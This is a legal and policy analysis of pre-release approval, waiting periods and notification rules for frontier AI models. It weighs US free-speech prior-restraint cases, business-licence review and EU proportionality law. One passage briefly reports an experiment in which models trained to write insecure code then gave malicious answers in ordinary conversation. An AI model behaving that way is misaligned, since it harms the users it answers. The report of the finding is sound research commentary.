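How much a developer loses by waiting depends on who else has to wait. Suppose company A finishes a model on day 0 and company B finishes a better one on day 49. If both must wait 30 days, A releases on day 30 and B on day 79, so A still leads for 49 days. If only A has to wait, it leads for 19 days. If only A has to wait and the wait is 60 days, B releases first and A never leads. The June 2026 shutdown was a case where only one company had to wait, because it took Anthropic's models offline for more than a third of a typical lead while competitors kept selling.

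A wait that applies to every developer mostly hurts users, who get each new model a month later. Progress need not slow down, though developers would earn their money later and might have less to spend on research. They could use some of the wait for testing they would have done anyway, and most proposals would let them keep using the model internally. The seven-week figure is also only a median. Half of the leading models lose first place sooner, and a model that drops to second place may still sell very well.

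An American rule would not bind a Chinese company that publishes a model's parameters from abroad. If that company is four months behind, a 30-day wait would cut American companies' lead to about three months, and a 60-day wait would cut it to about two. The shorter lead would hurt American companies, but their model would still come out first. The lead might shrink somewhat less than that, since foreign developers that rely on distillation would also have to wait for the American models.

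If reviews of AI models took as long as chemical reviews do, people could have been downloading an equally capable foreign model for about two months by day 181, and holding back the American one would protect nobody. A bill that requires an official decision needs to provide enough reviewers to make it on time, or let the release go ahead if they miss the deadline.

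## Permission to publish under US free-speech law

If a frontier model counts as speech under the First Amendment, an American law that requires permission to release it will face a much harder test in court than the rules for industries that don't sell speech, such as chemicals and drugs. Judges would call the requirement a *prior restraint*, meaning a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it occurs.

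Commentators use the term "prior restraint" more loosely. In May 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applied it in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* to the White House's refusal to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos. In law, a veto over a product is a prior restraint only if the product is speech, and no American appeals court appears to have decided whether an AI model is speech.

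### Why courts distrust licences

England controlled its printers for almost two centuries. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, nobody could print anything without a licence, every press had to be registered, and only 20 master printers could operate. The House of Commons let the system lapse in 1695. The Yale law professor Thomas Emerson, in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), notes that members complained about fees, searches and absurd rules but made no argument for free printing in principle. By 1791, when Americans adopted the First Amendment, lawyers had come to understand press freedom to mean at least that people could publish without a licence and face the consequences afterwards.

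The doctrine therefore concerns the method of restriction, so a state may be allowed to punish a publication after it appears but forbidden to screen it beforehand. Emerson gave several reasons for the difference. A licensing office examines everything, including what is plainly harmless, while a prosecutor looks only at what someone has complained about. Refusing a licence takes an official little effort, but a prosecution takes time, staff and money. A work that waits for clearance may be out of date when it appears. The applicant has no jury, and the official often decides in private. Emerson also wrote that "the function of the censor is to censor," meaning that officials have a professional interest in finding something to stop.

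Much of this applies to AI even if a model is not speech. An official will get the blame for clearing a model that later helps an attacker, but nobody will notice if the official holds back a harmless one.

Emerson also considered an argument for licences. Some publishers prefer them because, with one, they know in advance what the law permits and don't risk prison by guessing wrong. He accepted that this helps cautious publishers but thought the public loses because it never hears from bolder ones. Anthropic's wish for a clear statutory process resembles the cautious publisher's preference for a licence.

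He mainly criticised requirements to get approval from an executive official. He thought many of his points also applied, often less strongly, to court injunctions and to laws that make people register before they speak. An approval requirement for AI models is the kind of restraint he criticised most. Anthropic's draft bill relies on injunctions, and New York's disclosure statement is a form of registration.

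Vincent Blasi, writing in the Minnesota Law Review (1981), added that a licensing official has to judge speech in the abstract, before anyone has seen its effects. He also objected to the assumptions behind licensing that controversial speech is abnormally dangerous and that speakers should give up control over its timing. The first objection is weaker for AI, because officials can run a model before release and observe its behavior. But pre-release tests have been a poor guide to how models behave in use, so officials would still be guessing to some extent.

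Philip Hamburger, a legal historian at Columbia, takes a stricter view in "Getting Permission" (2007). He targets institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects at American universities. Overlawyered's *A tale of research permission* (2017) quotes his complaint that the rules "require the licensing of speech and the press" in the pursuit of knowledge. Hamburger argues that licensing is what the First Amendment most clearly forbids, so a good purpose doesn't make it constitutional. According to Unwritten Law's *Silencing Scholarship* (2025), the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group he founded, has since sued over the University of Tennessee board's decision to bar a doctoral student from interviewing people about the abuse of domestic workers. Review boards still operate at universities, so his theory has had little practical effect. If courts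 adopted it, a university group that needed permission to publish a model alongside a paper would have a strong case against that requirement.

Other scholars question the doctrine against prior restraints. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court extended it from licences to an injunction against a scandal sheet. John Jeffries argued in "Rethinking Prior Restraint" (1983) that this was a mistake. An injunction comes from a judge, names one speaker and can be clearer than a vague criminal law, so he thought courts should judge it by ordinary free-speech rules. Scordato (1989) went further and argued that the usual reasons for treating prior restraints as worse than later punishment are logically incoherent.

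Jeffries's doubts do little to support an AI licensing law, because he still thought official clearance deserved special hostility. *Prior Restraint and Censorship* likewise finds the "suffocating tendency" of universal clearance easier to see than the case against individual injunctions. On this view, a law would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it made officials persuade a judge to suspend a particular model than if it made every developer ask an agency for permission.

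### What the permit cases require

The Supreme Court developed its rules for permits in cases about pamphlets, rallies and films. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), a Jehovah's Witness named Alma Lovell had handed out religious literature in a Georgia town without the city manager's written permission. The ordinance did not say when he should grant permission. The Court struck it down even though she had never applied. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Court in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969) required "narrow, objective, and definite standards" for any licence to speak. India's 2024 advisory on AI models gave no criteria for permission, so it would have failed that test.

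*Thomas v. Collins* (1945) poses more of a problem for notification laws. R. J. Thomas, the president of the United Auto Workers, had not registered as an organiser when he asked people at a Texas rally to join a union. Registration required little more than his name and affiliation, and officials had no discretion to refuse a proper application. The Court still reversed his contempt conviction, five to four, holding that he should not have had to register before making a speech. It added that a state may impose a reasonable registration requirement on someone who collects money.

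New York's registration rule for AI developers is similar in form to the Texas law, but it covers only large companies, which are much more like the people collecting money than a man giving a speech.

The most important case for AI is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore theatre without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the film would have got a licence, but convicted him anyway. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, held that a state may require films to be submitted in advance only if it provides certain safeguards:

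- The censor must prove that the film falls outside the First Amendment's protection.
- Within a short fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court.
- Any restraint before the court rules must last only as long as a sound judicial process needs.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's law had none of these safeguards. The board had no deadline, an exhibitor whose film it rejected had to sue, and the film stayed banned in the meantime. In the one reported case that showed the timing, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six for final victory. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. Freedman was allowed to challenge the scheme without applying for a licence, so an AI developer could probably do the same on the day an approval law took effect.

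Later cases relaxed these rules in two ways. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, three justices thought that the city did not have to go to court itself, because an owner whose livelihood depends on a licence has a strong incentive to sue. That reasoning applies well to a large AI company but much less well to a student with an open model.

*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) made a larger exception. Campaigners for legal marijuana had objected to a rule requiring permits for park events with more than 50 people. Officials had 14 days to decide, could take 14 more, and could refuse only on listed grounds, such as a conflicting booking or damage from an earlier event. The Court held unanimously that the *Freedman* safeguards don't apply to a permit system that is *content-neutral*, meaning that officials don't consider what people will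 say. Such a system still needs adequate standards for officials' decisions and a way to challenge those decisions in court.

In the same year, the Court decided *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton*. An Ohio village required people to get a permit before going door to door to promote a cause. Permits were free, and the mayor issued them routinely. The Court struck down the requirement as applied to religious and political canvassing, partly because canvassers had to give up their anonymity and could not speak on the spur of the moment. The Court suggested that a rule limited to commercial sales might have survived. OpenAI has no anonymity to lose, but a rule that covered every hobbyist who publishes an altered model would be open to the anonymity objection.

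### How encryption controls shrank

The United States has already tried licensing software that people wanted to publish. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he would need a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the requirement kept him from freely teaching his own work or discussing it at conferences.

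Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and later that year she ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. That December, President Clinton moved licensing for non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, as the Ninth Circuit later recounted. Bernstein amended his complaint, and on 25 August 1997 Patel struck down the Commerce rules too. She put her order on hold during the government's appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

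A three-judge panel agreed with her on 6 May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher found that the rules burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards, the same faults the Supreme Court had found in *Lovell* and *Freedman*. The Commerce rules set a 90-day limit, but it no longer applied once officials referred an application to the President, and rejected applicants could not go to court. According to the Internet Library, Judge Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in the dissent.

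On 30 September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew this opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and they never ruled on the constitutional question. The opinion is therefore not settled law, though people often cite it that way. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* treats Patel's 1997 ruling as the leading case on encryption and speech, but that was a trial court decision, which other judges don't have to follow.

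Commerce rewrote its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Anyone could now publish encryption source code online without a licence if they emailed the government a copy or the web address by the time they published. They did not have to wait for an answer. In April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code as a way for programmers to exchange ideas. Peter Junger was a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for his class, and the Sixth Circuit sent his case back to the trial court to consider the new rules.

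In March 2021 Commerce dropped the email requirement too, except for code that uses non-standard cryptography. Sellers of some commercial encryption products must still file for a classification, but can generally export 30 days after filing. The government therefore imposes something like a waiting period on these products but barely controls published code.

Encryption controls first required permission, then notice, and eventually very little, while the rules for drugs, devices and chemicals became stricter. The lawsuits helped loosen the encryption controls, but so did lobbying by software companies and the availability of strong encryption from foreign firms. Officials also came to see encryption as protection for banks and hospitals. That argument is harder to make for a model that is good at breaking into their computers, so Commerce's loosening of encryption controls doesn't show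 that it would have to do the same for AI.

### Which part of a model might be speech

A release can involve several things, and the First Amendment might protect some of them but not others.

*Source code.* Engineers write, read and discuss the programs that train and run a model. Alex Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects these programs. But what code does can limit that protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be expressive but upheld an order forbidding a magazine publisher to post a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The copyright law behind the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas in it. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about the same law in 2022. Other courts have upheld limits on exporting nuclear simulation software and on sharing computer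 files for making untraceable guns.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, or parameters. People don't read these billions of numbers to learn what an author thinks, and the numbers function as instructions to a machine. That makes weights more like object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The *Bernstein* panel left object code out of its ruling.

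This is probably the better view, but there are decent replies to it. Most people can't read source code either, and the *Junger* court compared it to a musical score, which communicates to musicians. Researchers also exchange and study weights. A developer could also argue that weights are like a printing press. A press isn't speech, but the licensing law of 1662 covered presses as well as books, and the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983. If a state restricts a machine because of the words it produces, a court may apply the First Amendment even though the machine itself isn't speech.

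*Outputs.* A chatbot's answers look the most like speech, but it's unclear whose speech they are. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media companies exercise their own speech rights when they choose which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice" when a company leaves such choices to a language model, as quoted in Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025).

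Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, relied on that passage in May 2025 in a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. Conway refused, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, though she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

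The law professor Peter Salib argues in "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech" (2024) that nobody speaks when a chatbot answers, because the developer doesn't know what the model will write and the user didn't write it. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* raises similar doubts about chatbots that talk to children. On the other side, TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it "wacky" to question "whether words strung together are speech". A TechFreedom release on the paper says states have only narrow room to regulate.

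Mark and Scher take a middle position. They expect courts to reject speech rights for the model itself but to protect text that a person produces with it, much as courts protect corporate spending on political messages. They also point to the rights of listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive Communist propaganda through the mail, even though the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights. This is the best argument for protecting outputs, because it works even if Salib is right that nobody is speaking. It is weaker against a release rule than against a ban on certain answers, since a user who has to wait a month for a new model can still ask the old one.

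A company doesn't lose First Amendment protection by charging for access to its model, just as a newspaper doesn't by charging for copies. But *Thomas v. Collins* and *Watchtower* both left the state more room to require registration when money changes hands. Customers of a hosted model also receive no code or weights, so a court would have to decide what the state was blocking. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies the same difficulty in the June export order.

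Models can take actions as well as produce text. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit denied First Amendment protection to a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, because its sellers expected people to follow the signals mechanically. An agent that breaks into a network by itself is even less like one person communicating with another.

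### When the danger is in the words

Whether *Freedman* applies to an AI law may depend on how officials test models. If they check whether a model can get through a simulated company network, they are measuring what it does rather than what it says. A court could treat that as content-neutral and ask only whether the rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. If officials score written answers about pathogens, they are judging content, and the government would face *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling interest and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it. A requirement that models pass a test of "core socialist values", as in China, would fail that standard.

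Mark and Scher expect a real licensing law to include both kinds of test. They also point out that training a model to pass a safety test can change its answers on unrelated subjects. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some of the models then gave malicious answers in ordinary conversation. A developer could use such findings to argue that a mandatory test changes a model's speech, even if officials only wanted to make the model safer.

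Courts have occasionally let the government block publication of dangerous information. In *Near*, the Court said that a government could prevent publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. But in 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wanted proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Even so, at least five justices agreed that the Constitution allows some prior restraints on national security grounds, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*.

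The closest legal parallel to AI is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together without access to secret documents. Judge Robert Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could cost lives and make free speech pointless. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article.

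The ruling helps supporters of AI licensing because the judge blocked publication over a risk that was neither certain nor immediate. It is a weak precedent, though, since it came from a trial judge and no appeals court ruled on it. Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically covered nuclear weapons data. The order became useless once the information was published elsewhere, as an order against one AI model would if a foreign competitor published an equally capable one.

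Mark and Scher prefer *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress punish people who gave designated terrorist groups even peaceful advice, without proof that any attack was coming. They think the same reasoning would cover a model that helps people make biological weapons, but are less sure about loss of control, which a judge may find too speculative. That seems right, though *Holder* concerned a criminal ban on working with named groups, not a licence that everyone must get before publishing.

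### Two designs tested against *Freedman*

Suppose Congress is choosing between two rules. One requires developers to get an agency's approval before release, puts the burden of proof on them, and sets no deadline for the agency. The other requires developers to wait 30 days, after which they can release the model unless the agency objects.

| *Freedman* safeguard | Open-ended approval | 30-day wait that lapses on silence |
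|---|---|---|
| The state proves its case | Fails, because the developer must prove safety | Passes if the agency must justify its objection |
| A short fixed time to permit release or go to court | Fails | Passes if an objection means going to court; fails if the agency's word is enough |
| Only a brief restraint before a court rules | Fails, because the model stays off the market | Passes during the wait; after an objection, only if the law sets a limit |
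| A prompt final ruling | Fails unless the law sets a timetable | Fails unless the law sets a timetable |

Open-ended approval closely resembles the Maryland film law. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow approval regulation if it had clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and if the government had to justify any refusal. But they also describe approval as a system in which companies must demonstrate safety before release. Congress can't easily combine the two, because if officials must prove that a model is dangerous, companies no longer have to prove that it is safe, which is the feature the law's supporters value most. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a retitled version of their paper, claims only that speech protection "does not foreclose regulation".

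The 30-day wait does better, but ending it when officials don't object meets only part of the test. If a model is speech, an official's objection can't be final, and press accounts of the American AI Security Act don't mention any role for a judge. The bill would be much less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge if the National Security Agency had to ask a court for an order before the wait ended, as the Commerce Department would under Anthropic's draft.

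The length of the wait could also be a problem. In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance under which 50 to 57 days could pass before the case reached a judge. In 1971 the Court gave customs officers 14 days to go to court over seized pictures and allowed 60 days for the court to finish. A 30-day review with a 30-day extension is longer than the wait the Court rejected in the Chicago case. But Brennan wrote in *Freedman* that different media may need different time limits, and that a state could let exhibitors submit films well before opening night. A frontier model takes longer to examine than a film, and letting developers file before training ended would shorten their delay.

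How exposed each design is depends on what a court thinks a model is:

- If it is a machine, the First Amendment threatens neither law.
- If it is working code with some expression in it, as in *Corley*, and the tests are content-neutral, the *Chicago Park District* rules apply. The wait would probably survive with clear standards and a right to sue. Approval without a deadline would be in trouble, because an agency could refuse simply by never deciding.
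- If the outputs are speech and officials judge their content, approval would almost certainly fail. The wait might fail too, even with a judge involved.

The *Freedman* safeguards would not make every law in the last group constitutional. The Court allowed Maryland to screen films because the state was screening for obscenity, which it may ban outright. There is no settled category of dangerous technical information that a state may ban in the same way, so the government would also have to win the argument it won in *Progressive*. Courts would strike down a law that made every newspaper wait 30 days to publish, even if judges reviewed each case promptly.

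The risk of violating free-speech law is therefore lowest when a pre-release check covers hosted commercial products, and highest when it covers researchers who publish a model with its code and an explanatory paper, as Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. But the safety argument for a check is also strongest for published models. Congress could reduce the legal risk by applying the waiting period only to weights that exceed a defined capability threshold and exempting the paper and the code.

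## Notice and permission for conduct that is not speech

If courts treat the release of a hosted model as the sale of a product, most of the free-speech objections no longer apply, and neither do the *Freedman* safeguards against slow or unaccountable censors. A developer would then rely on the much weaker protection the US Constitution gives ordinary business. European law protects business more strongly, and a European court may strike down a permission rule because a notice rule would have been enough.

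### How American courts review business licences

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955). Oklahoma had barred opticians, who grind lenses and fit frames, from putting even a customer's old lenses into new frames without a prescription. A trial court found this unreasonable because an optician could measure a broken lens and copy it. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice William O. Douglas's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) conceded that the law might often impose "a needless, wasteful requirement", but considered it enough that legislators might have had a reason for it, such as a belief that more eye examinations would catch more disease.

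Under rational-basis review, the state doesn't have to show that legislators had its reason for a law in mind or that the evidence supports it. An AI licensing law would almost certainly survive this review, since Congress could point to the Hugging Face break-in and several others. The Court let Oklahoma exempt sellers of ready-made glasses from its eyewear law, so a legislature could probably exempt small AI companies even if some of their models were just as dangerous.

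In its commentary *Williamson v. Lee Optical (1955)*, the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, complains that the Court ignored how the law enriched one group of sellers at another's expense. Critics of AI licensing fear the same result. A few federal appeals courts have since struck down rules that only protected established businesses. In 2013, for example, the Fifth Circuit let Louisiana monks sell coffins without becoming funeral directors. But an AI law with a plausible safety purpose would differ clearly from the rules struck down in those cases.

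Agency officials have less freedom than legislators because an agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges have interpreted unclear statutes themselves rather than deferring to the agency. The Supreme Court also expects clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. An agency that used an export statute to create a general AI licence would be vulnerable on both points, though judges tend to be more lenient about national security.

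The Constitution also generally entitles a company to notice and some kind of hearing before the state revokes its licence. A new applicant usually has that protection only if the statute entitles everyone who meets its conditions to a licence. In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing later. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1908, after Chicago health officials demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they thought had gone bad. The provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act follow the same pattern.

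Clear standards matter less when the government regulates conduct that is not speech. Congress only has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts have accepted phrases as loose as "the public interest". Criminal penalties require more precision, because people must be able to tell what the law forbids.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a federal agency's decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or can't connect the decision to the evidence. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic would have been hard to defend under that standard. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, cited security executive Katie Moussouris's view that what Fable 5 revealed about software flaws was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. A court would have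 expected Commerce to consider that.

However, the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from this kind of review. Anthropic or its customers would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it reasoned badly. A new AI statute would have the same exemption only if Congress included one.

A developer whose application gets no answer could sue over unreasonable delay, but judges rarely intervene until a delay has lasted years. The median leading model holds the lead for about seven weeks, so a lawsuit would be nearly useless to an AI company unless the statute sets a deadline.

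### Permits for a constitutional right

The state can sometimes require a permit even for conduct that the Constitution protects. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Assn., Inc. v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that required applicants for a license to carry a handgun in public to show "proper cause", which meant a greater need for self-protection than other people had. Officials could therefore refuse someone who met every other condition.

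In a footnote, the Court distinguished the "shall-issue" laws of 43 states, which require officials to give a permit to anyone who meets listed conditions, such as passing a background check or a safety course. It called these laws' standards "narrow, objective, and definite", the words it had used in *Shuttlesworth*. But it left room for challenges where "lengthy wait times" or "exorbitant fees" keep ordinary people from exercising the right. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy asked whether "lengthy" meant weeks, months or years.

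In *Maryland Shall Issue, Inc. v. Wes Moore* (2024), the Fourth Circuit considered a state law that requires most people to get a licence before buying a handgun. An applicant must be at least 21, live in Maryland, take a four-hour course, give fingerprints and pay $50. The police then have 30 days to issue the licence. An earlier panel had struck the law down, but 14 of the 16 judges who reheard the case voted to uphold it. The majority acknowledged that the *Bruen* footnote was not part of the Supreme Court's ruling, but followed it anyway and treated shall-issue laws as presumptively constitutional.

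The plaintiffs argued that any delay violated their rights. The majority disagreed, noting that in early 2018 no complete application had been pending for more than 15 days and that the police had processed some within 24 hours. It also cited a Fifth Circuit ruling that a 10-day wait for a background check was not lengthy. A state that took the full 30 days every time would have a weaker defence, and one that took six months might lose.

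Nobody has a constitutional right to release an AI model unless the model is speech, so Congress has more freedom here than Maryland did. Still, *Bruen* helps show which approval laws would survive if a court found that a right was involved. An official can check an applicant's age and training certificate without much judgement, but deciding whether a model is "safe" requires weighing facts and forming an opinion, which the Court disliked in New York's law. A rule requiring officials to approve any model that scores below a set level on named tests would be much more like Maryland's.

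### When notice works as a veto

Courts may also consider a notification rule's practical effect rather than only its label. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court considered a Pennsylvania law that generally required a married woman to tell her husband before having an abortion. The law gave him no power to refuse. The Court struck down the requirement because some husbands would use abuse or coercion to stop the abortion, so the requirement would give them what LexPlug's *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* calls "a de facto veto".

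Pennsylvania argued that its spousal notification rule affected only about 1% of women seeking abortions, since most were unmarried and most wives told their husbands anyway. The Court instead judged the rule by its effect on the women it restricted. In the same case, the Court upheld a 24-hour waiting period, though it accepted that travel could often make the delay much longer than a day.

The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), and *Casey* never concerned business. But its reasoning about notice is useful for AI, because the effect of a notice depends on what the recipient can do with it. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the Commerce Department before release but gives the department no power to object. If officials answer some notices by mentioning export controls, and those developers then hold their models back, the law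 works as an approval requirement for them. Showing that most developers file without trouble would not help the government much.

A large company is far better able to resist pressure than a woman with a violent husband, and a court would want evidence of threats before treating a duty to file notice as a veto. A company might cite as evidence Kessler's remark to Congress about the "tools" available against developers that decline voluntary review. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring that notices go to an agency without export powers, or by forbidding officials to use the notices as a reason for restrictions under other laws.

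### Why Europe preferred a declaration

European judges have compared notice and permission directly. In November 1992, police stopped Aldo Bordessa at the Spanish border on his way to France and found about 50 million pesetas, roughly €300,000, hidden in his car. Spain required travellers to declare sums above 1 million pesetas and to get authorisation for sums above 5 million. Bordessa had no authorisation, so the police arrested him and confiscated the money.

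In *Bordessa and Others* (1995), the European Court of Justice accepted that Spain had good reasons to monitor large movements of cash, including preventing tax evasion, drug trafficking and terrorism. But requiring authorisation stopped every transfer until an official agreed to it, which left the free movement of money at the official's discretion. The Court reasoned that Spain could supervise transfers effectively by requiring a declaration instead, without holding them up. Spain objected that it needed the authorisation rule to make violations a crime, but the Court rejected this because Spain had not shown that it couldn't punish people for failing to declare.

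In *Sanz de Lera and Others* (1995), the Court reached the same result for money leaving the EU. It described an adequate declaration system as one in which travellers state who they are and what they plan to do, and officials examine the declaration rapidly and investigate in time if something looks wrong.

The Court accepts some permission requirements. In *Asociación Profesional de Empresas Navieras de Líneas Regulares (Analir) and Others* (2001), shipping companies challenged a Spanish rule requiring authorisation to run regular services to the country's islands. The Court held that Spain could require authorisation if a route really needed public support and a milder system, such as declarations after the fact, would not be enough. Officials had to use objective, non-discriminatory criteria that companies knew in advance, and anyone affected had to have a legal remedy.

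Two rulings from June 2002 concerned something closer to a power to block. The Court ruled against France, which had required ministerial approval before anyone bought a large stake in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine and had let its minister oppose certain transfers of assets. According to the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering (2002), the Court generally prefers powers to oppose over requirements for advance approval, but it rejected France's power to oppose transfers because no objective criteria limited it. The Court upheld Belgium's similar power over gas companies. European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on ‘golden shares’* (2002) explains that the companies needed no prior approval and that the government had to intervene within strict time limits.

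### Applying the European test to AI

The Court uses a proportionality test, which has up to four steps:

1. The rule must pursue a legitimate public aim.
2. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim and does so consistently.
3. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder rule would achieve the aim.
4. Its burden must not be excessive compared with its benefit. The Court often considers this together with the third step.

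If an EU country required approval for every frontier model, preventing epidemics and large cyberattacks would plainly be a legitimate aim. The requirement's suitability would be less certain because a check at release misses harm from internal use, but a rule can be suitable without solving the whole problem.

Inconsistent exemptions could cause more difficulty. In a case about Austrian dental clinics, summarised by Lexploria, the EU Court of Justice rejected a permit rule partly because it exempted group practices that offered much the same treatment. In *Lee Optical*, by contrast, Justice Douglas wrote for the US Supreme Court that a law need not be logically consistent with its aims. A legislature that licensed large AI companies but exempted a small one with an equally dangerous model could expect to win easily in the US court but face closer scrutiny in the EU court.

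The third step depends mostly on how the developer supplies the model. Officials can order a hosted model switched off if they find a serious danger after release. Someone might misuse it before then, so notice gives slightly less protection than approval. But a state would have trouble showing that it needed to hold back every hosted model to prevent such misuse, especially if developers had to give notice a few weeks before release.

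No order can recall a model's parameters once they are published. EU law already addresses this kind of problem. The section on authorisations in the 2006 Services Directive lets member states require permission for a service only if a milder measure would not work, "in particular because an *a posteriori* inspection would take place too late".

Simple notice would therefore not be enough for published models, but a waiting period might be, unless officials still can't judge the model when it ends. Under the directive, officials must normally set a deadline for their decision in advance, may extend it once with reasons, and are taken to have approved if they don't reply. A country can choose a different rule on silence if an overriding public interest justifies it, and a government could argue that the risk of an irreversible release does. Its argument would be strongest if it required approval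 only for releasing the parameters of models above a measured capability threshold, published its criteria and allowed an appeal.

Under the directive, the deadline starts only when officials have all the documents, so an applicant gains nothing by leaving some out. But officials must tell the applicant as quickly as possible what is missing, which makes it harder for them to repeatedly delay the deadline. The American AI Security Act could use both rules.

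The Court has been more willing to accept permits where the science is uncertain and health is at risk. In 2003 it agreed that Denmark could in principle require approval before companies sold foods with added vitamins, provided officials refused only on evidence of a real risk. Denmark lost because it had refused products without such evidence. On that reasoning, a state could not reject an AI model merely because nobody had proved it safe, but it would not have to wait until someone got hurt.

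In *Canal Satélite Digital SL v Administración General del Estado*, a 2002 case on television decoders, the European Court of Justice held that a country should not repeat checks that a product had already passed elsewhere. The developer of a model that had passed a German review would therefore have a strong argument against repeating the same tests in France.

These cases mainly restrict national governments. The EU's own legislature must also act proportionately, but the Court gives it much more freedom and usually intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. EU law already requires approval for medicines and genetically modified crops. An EU-wide licence for frontier models would therefore be easier to defend than a national one, even if requiring only notice would work nearly as well.

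### The scholars' dispute over permits

The legal scholar Richard Epstein thinks permits give officials too much leverage, even when courts allow them. In *The Permit Power Meets the Constitution* (1995), he argued that they reverse the proper order, in which the state or a neighbour must go to court and show that someone is about to cause harm. Under a permit law, everyone must ask before acting, and an official can demand favours in return for an answer. A company that loses money every week it waits will often agree to a condition it could have defeated in court.

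Courts have limited this kind of bargaining in land-use cases. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if the couple allowed the public to walk across their land. The Supreme Court held that such a condition must relate to the harm the building would cause. If judges applied that rule to AI, a demand for early access to a model would probably pass, since officials need access to judge the risk. A demand for free computing power for government research, which Anthropic promised after the June shutdown, would be harder to justify. But the rule protects property owners from having to give up land or money for a building permit, and a court might well refuse to extend it to product releases.

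Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl replied to Epstein in *The Permit Power Revisited* (2014). They agreed that the permit power is vast and open to abuse, but thought he had treated all permits as if officials decided each case individually. Many permits are *general permits*, in which an agency approves a category of activity in advance and sets conditions. Anyone who meets the conditions can go ahead, sometimes after filing a notice. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses general permits for small construction projects in wetlands, and keeps individual review for projects that could do more damage.

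A general permit for AI might cover hosted models that score below set levels on hacking and biology tests and have specified safeguards. A developer that met the conditions would file its results and release the model that day, while officials would individually review any model that scored above those levels. Officials would have little chance to bargain over ordinary releases, and a small staff could concentrate on the few models that worried them.

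The arrangement depends on honest test results, and the agreed tests soon go out of date, which is also the main weakness of an FDA-style change plan. The Corps' general permits can last for five years, which would be far too long for AI.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for deciding when the state should set rules in advance instead of letting victims sue afterwards. Lawsuits work better when companies know more than officials about the risks, and they cost less to administer because courts act only after harm has occurred. Rules in advance work better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims might never manage to sue it.

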